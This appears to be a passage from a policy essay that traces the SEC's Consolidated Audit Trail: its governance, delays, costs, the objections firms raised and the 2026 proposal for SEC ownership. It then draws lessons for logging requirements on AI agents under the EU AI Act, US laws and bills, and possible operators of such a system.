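Brokers have only an Advisory Committee. Its members may attend meetings and give their views, but the Operating Committee can vote to meet without them and can withhold confidential information. Citadel Securities told the SEC in 2023 that the Operating Committee had "completely ignored" the advisers' recommendations. The SEC can't easily give brokers a vote. It tried to for the price data plan, but Nasdaq and other exchanges sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed that only self-regulatory organizations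 may vote on such committees.

In comments on the concept release, SIFMA (2026) argues that the exchanges' control is mostly nominal. The SEC wrote the rule, has to approve any material change to the plan and can change the plan directly. Its staff also interpret what the plan requires, and the exchanges and FINRA say these interpretations made the system much more complex and expensive. SIFMA adds that the SEC used CAT data extensively to develop four proposals for new stock market rules in 2022 and 2023.

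SIFMA represents firms that want to pay less, but its description of the incentives seems accurate. The SEC could ask for more without paying for it, the exchanges could expect brokers to cover much of the cost, and brokers could only object in writing.

### Missed deadlines and a new contractor

The exchanges and FINRA missed their first deadline before they had hired anyone to build the system.

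| Step | Original deadline | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA submit a plan | April 2013 | September 2014 |
| They start reporting | November 2017 | November 2018 |
| Large brokers start reporting | November 2018 | June 2020 |
| Small brokers start reporting | November 2019 | June 2020 to December 2021 |
| The whole system is complete | December 2022 (set in 2020) | July 2024 |

In January 2017, the exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies to build the CAT. Thesys was an affiliate of Tradeworx, a trading firm that had supplied the SEC with a tool for analyzing market data. FINRA, which had run OATS since the 1990s, was one of the losing bidders. In February 2019, after the delays listed in the table, the exchanges and FINRA dropped Thesys and gave the work to FINRA, which set up a subsidiary for it.

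Large brokers started reporting 16 months later, even though the pandemic postponed the start by two months. FINRA's experience with OATS clearly helped. But the contractor can't have caused the 17-month delay in submitting a plan, because the main task then was to get competing exchanges to agree on a document.

The new schedule was also more realistic. In April 2020 the SEC let brokers start in five phases, which ran as follows:

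1. simple stock orders, in June 2020
2. simple options orders, in July 2020
3. more complex stock orders, in April 2021
4. complex options orders and orders that people handle manually, in December 2021
5. customer and account information, in July 2022

Firms could therefore practice on the easy cases, and the processor could find faults in its own checks before the difficult ones arrived.

The SEC had meanwhile lost patience, and in September 2019 it proposed that the exchanges and FINRA publish a full implementation plan and quarterly progress reports, and send each document to their chief executives or equivalent officers (SEC, 2019). It adopted these requirements in May 2020 and also set four target dates. The later the exchanges and FINRA finished, the less of their spending they could recover from brokers.

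According to SIFMA, these penalties led the exchanges and FINRA to build most of the CAT in a hurry between 2020 and 2024, without much control over the total cost. That seems likely, since the penalties depended only on dates. An organization that could save $10 million by redesigning a function had a good reason not to try if the redesign would make it miss a target date.

Even the completion date is generous, because the exemptions for spoken quotes and combined orders were in force then and still are.

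### Which objections proved right

Firms objected to the CAT on five main grounds.

| Objection | What firms argued | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The SEC's estimates were too low, and nobody had a reason to control spending | Right about the database |
| Liability | Brokers shouldn't bear the losses from a leak they couldn't prevent | The SEC agreed |
| Privacy | Regulators didn't need everyone's personal details in one place | The SEC came to agree |
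| Legal authority | No statute allows the SEC to order such a system | Undecided |
| Feasibility | Firms couldn't report or link the required data | Wrong about most orders, right about some |

The cost objection has the strongest evidence, because budgets and court rulings confirmed it. Even the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in 2025 that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief", as Randall reports. Firms' estimates of their own costs were less reliable. In the dispute over spoken and typed quotes, for example, the SEC had good reason to think the estimates were inflated.

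The dispute over liability started before brokers had reported anything. In early 2020, the exchanges and FINRA wanted each broker to sign an agreement limiting what the exchanges and FINRA would owe after a breach. SIFMA challenged this at the SEC, and the two sides settled in May, so brokers could start reporting without accepting the limit. A later attempt to write a $500 cap on this liability into the plan also failed.

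The privacy objection changed the system most. The SEC removed customers' names as a precaution, not in response to a theft, so the critics' prediction remains largely untested.

Critics of the CAT's legal authority have won only on side issues. The appeals court in Atlanta struck down the SEC's approval of the fees but did not strike down the CAT itself, and the privacy suit in Texas has been on hold while the SEC reviews the system.

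The objections about feasibility are the most instructive for anyone designing a new audit trail. The general warnings were wrong, since firms now report billions of events a day with an error rate well below 1%. But brokers correctly said that their own books didn't contain the exchange's port settings, and that some purchases had no single customer order behind them. No deadline could change either fact. Overall, firms were quite reliable about which data their systems lacked and much less reliable about what it would cost to collect. A regulator could therefore ask an objector to name the data field, show where the data would have to come from, and report a few hundred real cases as a trial.

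### What firms wanted to keep

Few large firms now want to abolish the CAT. Brokers have already paid for their CAT reporting systems and would have to start again with a completely new audit trail. SIFMA wants to keep the CAT and retire the electronic blue sheets for stocks and listed options, because its members have to support both. It also opposes cutting the database's costs by giving brokers more work.

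SIFMA even worries that the CAT may cover too little. Companies are developing tokenized shares, which exist as entries on a blockchain. If the SEC lets people trade them outside exchanges and brokers, those trades won't appear in the CAT unless the SEC writes a new rule. SIFMA warns that regulators would then have a detailed history of only some of the trading in economically identical shares. The warning is correct, though SIFMA's stronger motive may be that its members would face competitors with no reporting costs.

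The exchanges need the data too. Nasdaq and Cboe asked the SEC to give all self-regulatory organizations equal access to it, according to Legis1. Some exchanges do their own surveillance and could lose that ability if a new owner limited the full data to the SEC and FINRA.

### The SEC's proposal to take over

*SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) traces the SEC's review of the CAT to calls from SIFMA and FINRA for changes to its funding and oversight. In an August 2026 letter to the chair of the CAT's Operating Committee, SEC Chair Atkins wrote that the theme of hundreds of public comments was that investors and firms want the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the system (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Markets Media, 2026). He had told his staff to look for funding, draft a rule and work out what resources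 the SEC would need, and he expected the transition to last until late 2027.

The SEC issued the proposal, "Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail", on November 20. It would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26. The SEC would own the CAT, Congress would fund it, and exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC "or its designee".

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the SEC reasoned that, with one vote for each exchange and none for the SEC, disputes about cost and priorities were hard to resolve, and those who paid for the CAT never fully controlled it. SIFMA had made a similar argument in June. Atkins said the change would make the system "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs". Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes that Commissioner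 Mark Uyeda also issued a statement.

Daily operations might change little. Atkins wanted to keep the current infrastructure and reporting specifications, and SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could keep running the system. Firms might report the same fields to the same contractor, which would work for the SEC instead of the exchanges.

The legal basis could change more. Judging by its number, the rule would probably rest on Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC require exchanges and brokers to keep records and submit reports. The SEC has defended the CAT under this section and under the 1975 law on the national market system. Relying mainly on Section 17 would avoid the argument over whether the 1975 law covers surveillance but would not answer the privacy objections.

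Support is unusually broad. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX had backed congressional funding before the proposal came out. The American Securities Association, which spent years fighting the CAT as a "honeypot of sensitive investor information", also welcomed the proposal. Most disagreement so far is about conditions, such as Better Markets' demand that the SEC secure the money first, though the Competitive Enterprise Institute would still prefer to abolish the CAT. Opponents have until January 25, 2027, to comment.

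Randall writes that the SEC wants to cut the CAT's running costs by more than $100 million a year. A change of owner seems unlikely to save that much while firms report substantially the same data. According to SIFMA, the 2026 budget had fallen to about $147 million by March, $101 million below the first budget for 2025. Most of the $100 million may therefore be savings the SEC has already made.

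The proposal would give the SEC a reason to limit what it spends on the database, but not the same reason to limit what brokers spend on reporting, which probably costs several times as much and would stay outside the SEC's budget. If the SEC ran short of money, it might even move work from the database to the brokers. Funding by Congress can also stop, as it did when the US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, so the SEC would need a way to keep the CAT running through the next shutdown.

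### What the EU AI Act requires

No law for AI agents comes close to Rule 613. The nearest is the EU's AI Act, but its three main logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which sells the system or puts it into use under its own name | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
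| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The provider is often not the company that developed the model. If a software company builds a recruiting agent on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own brand, the software company is the provider and has to design the log. The employer that uses the agent is the deployer. Authorities can ask the provider for the logs it controls, and a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

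Article 12 describes the purpose of the log more than its content. The log must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who checked the result

The Act has no such list for a recruiting agent. It doesn't specify whether the log must include the system prompt, blocked tool calls or the identifier of a task that came from another company. Two providers could comply and still produce logs that nobody can link together, which was the problem with US market data before the CAT.

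The high-risk category also leaves out most everyday agents. The agent that sent the misdirected email and the two that misdirected the parcel would not normally qualify. SIFMA's point about tokenized shares applies here too, although this comparison is an inference. When a company gives a high-risk task to a general office agent, the logging duties begin to apply, possibly without the company or anyone else noticing.

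The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. For uses such as hiring and lending, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The European Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause in major parts of the Act. They had a reasonable case, since a provider can't easily design a log to a standard that doesn't exist. But industry experts help to write the standards, so companies can gain time if the work goes slowly. The SEC faced a similar problem when it had to wait for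 the exchanges to write the CAT plan.

### Other laws, standards and bills

Some older or more general rules also cover agents, usually because they apply to any software in a certain place:

- **US hospitals and insurers.** Federal health privacy rules require them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records.
- **Employers in California.** Since October 2025 they have had to keep data from automated hiring and employment decisions for four years.
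- **Network operators in China.** The Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months.

An investigator would learn something useful from each, but none would provide an agent's trace. A hospital's log might show that the agent's account opened 20 patient files in a minute, but it would not show who gave the instruction or what the agent did with the files unless the hospital chose to record more.

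California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires the developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't specify what records deployers must keep, so a developer could have to report an incident without a log that explains it.

ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on logging for AI systems, could fill most of the gap in Article 12, but it was still a draft in 2025. Europe's standards bodies, which are writing the detailed standards for the AI Act, missed their original 2025 deadline. NIST's work on agent identity and auditing is voluntary and started only in 2026.

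Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer (December 2026), reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The proposals concentrate on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, but the draft SAFE AI Act could also affect logs indirectly, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

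The effect of liability on logging would depend on who has the burden of proof. If a developer could escape liability by showing that the deployer had given the agent excessive permissions, it would want detailed records. If the victim had to prove that the model was at fault, the developer might prefer to have none. A bill could prevent this by letting courts presume that a required log the company failed to keep would have counted against it.

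### What AI companies have said

AI companies generally recommend keeping track of what agents do, but have said much less about legal duties to store the records. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) lists seven practices for safer agents, offered as a starting point for discussion. They include making an agent's activity legible to its user, monitoring it automatically, and ensuring the agent can be traced to a responsible person. In its August 2025 framework for safe agents, Anthropic also calls for transparency about what an agent is doing and why, so that people can correct it. Neither document specifies how long records must be kept or which fields they must contain.

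The companies' positions on California's SB 53 give some idea of how they might react to a logging law. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI urged the state to treat companies that already followed federal or European arrangements as compliant. Complying with several sets of rules does add costs, and the CAT's experience with duplicate systems supports this concern. But a logging law with such an exemption would require no more of those companies than the rules they already follow, and the EU's provisions on agent logs are thin.

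OpenAI objected to an order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, but it was also defending itself in a copyright case, so the objection is weak evidence of its view on safety records.

Unlike brokers, AI companies have not yet had to estimate the cost of a specific proposal. If a regulator proposes a list of fields, the companies' objections will probably fall under the same five headings.

### Who could run a system for agents

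Four kinds of organization could hold or manage records of agents' actions.

| Operator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Can see the same fault at many deployers | Lack the tools' side, and may be at fault themselves |
| Deployers | Have the fullest record of each task | See only their own agents, and may be at fault themselves |
| An industry body | Knows the technology and can agree on common fields | Its largest members may control it |
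| A public agency | Can demand records and has no product to defend | Depends on public money, and raises fears of surveillance |

A handful of developers could cover a large share of the world's agents, much as a few data centers cover most stock trading. But zero-retention contracts prevent developers from keeping some of the text, and they can't see what happens after a tool receives a request. They also receive no data from people who run downloaded models at home.

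Deployers have to keep the detailed logs, because much of the information exists only in their systems. Who should set the required fields and run any shared parts, such as the index of coded entries, is still an open question.

An industry body could start soonest. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, set up an Agentic AI Foundation to look after the Model Context Protocol and other tools for agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block, a payments company, contributed the first projects. The engineers who maintain these protocols are well placed to add a field for a handoff number, but less well placed to decide how long a company must keep records that could be used against it.

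Applying the CAT's lessons to agents is an inference, but they suggest that such a body should give each corporate group one vote, however many subsidiaries it has, and let deployers and tool providers vote as well as developers. A US statute stood in the way of giving brokers a vote, but none prevents this for agents. Even with these rules, members who all want low costs may agree on very short logs, so somebody outside the industry has to set the minimum.

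That points to a public agency, but an agency that paid for none of the system would repeat the SEC's mistake. If it paid for the shared index from its own budget, it would have to decide whether each extra field was worth the money. The agency should also publish an estimate of what deployers spend on logging and update it with real figures every year or two, which the SEC has not done for brokers.

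The agency needn't run the index itself. The SEC may keep FINRA's subsidiary as its contractor, and an AI regulator could also hire a contractor. The regulator should then own the data and the specifications, so that it can replace the contractor without writing off the system. The exchanges and FINRA wrote off their system when they dropped Thesys.

It would also make sense for the agency to phase in logging, starting with payments made by agents, for which banks already keep a second record, and then adding deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. If it penalizes companies for missing deadlines, it should also judge them on the cost and quality of the resulting system. Any temporary exemption should come with a trial that shows whether companies can collect the missing data. Otherwise the agency may keep extending the exemption, as the SEC has done for combined orders.
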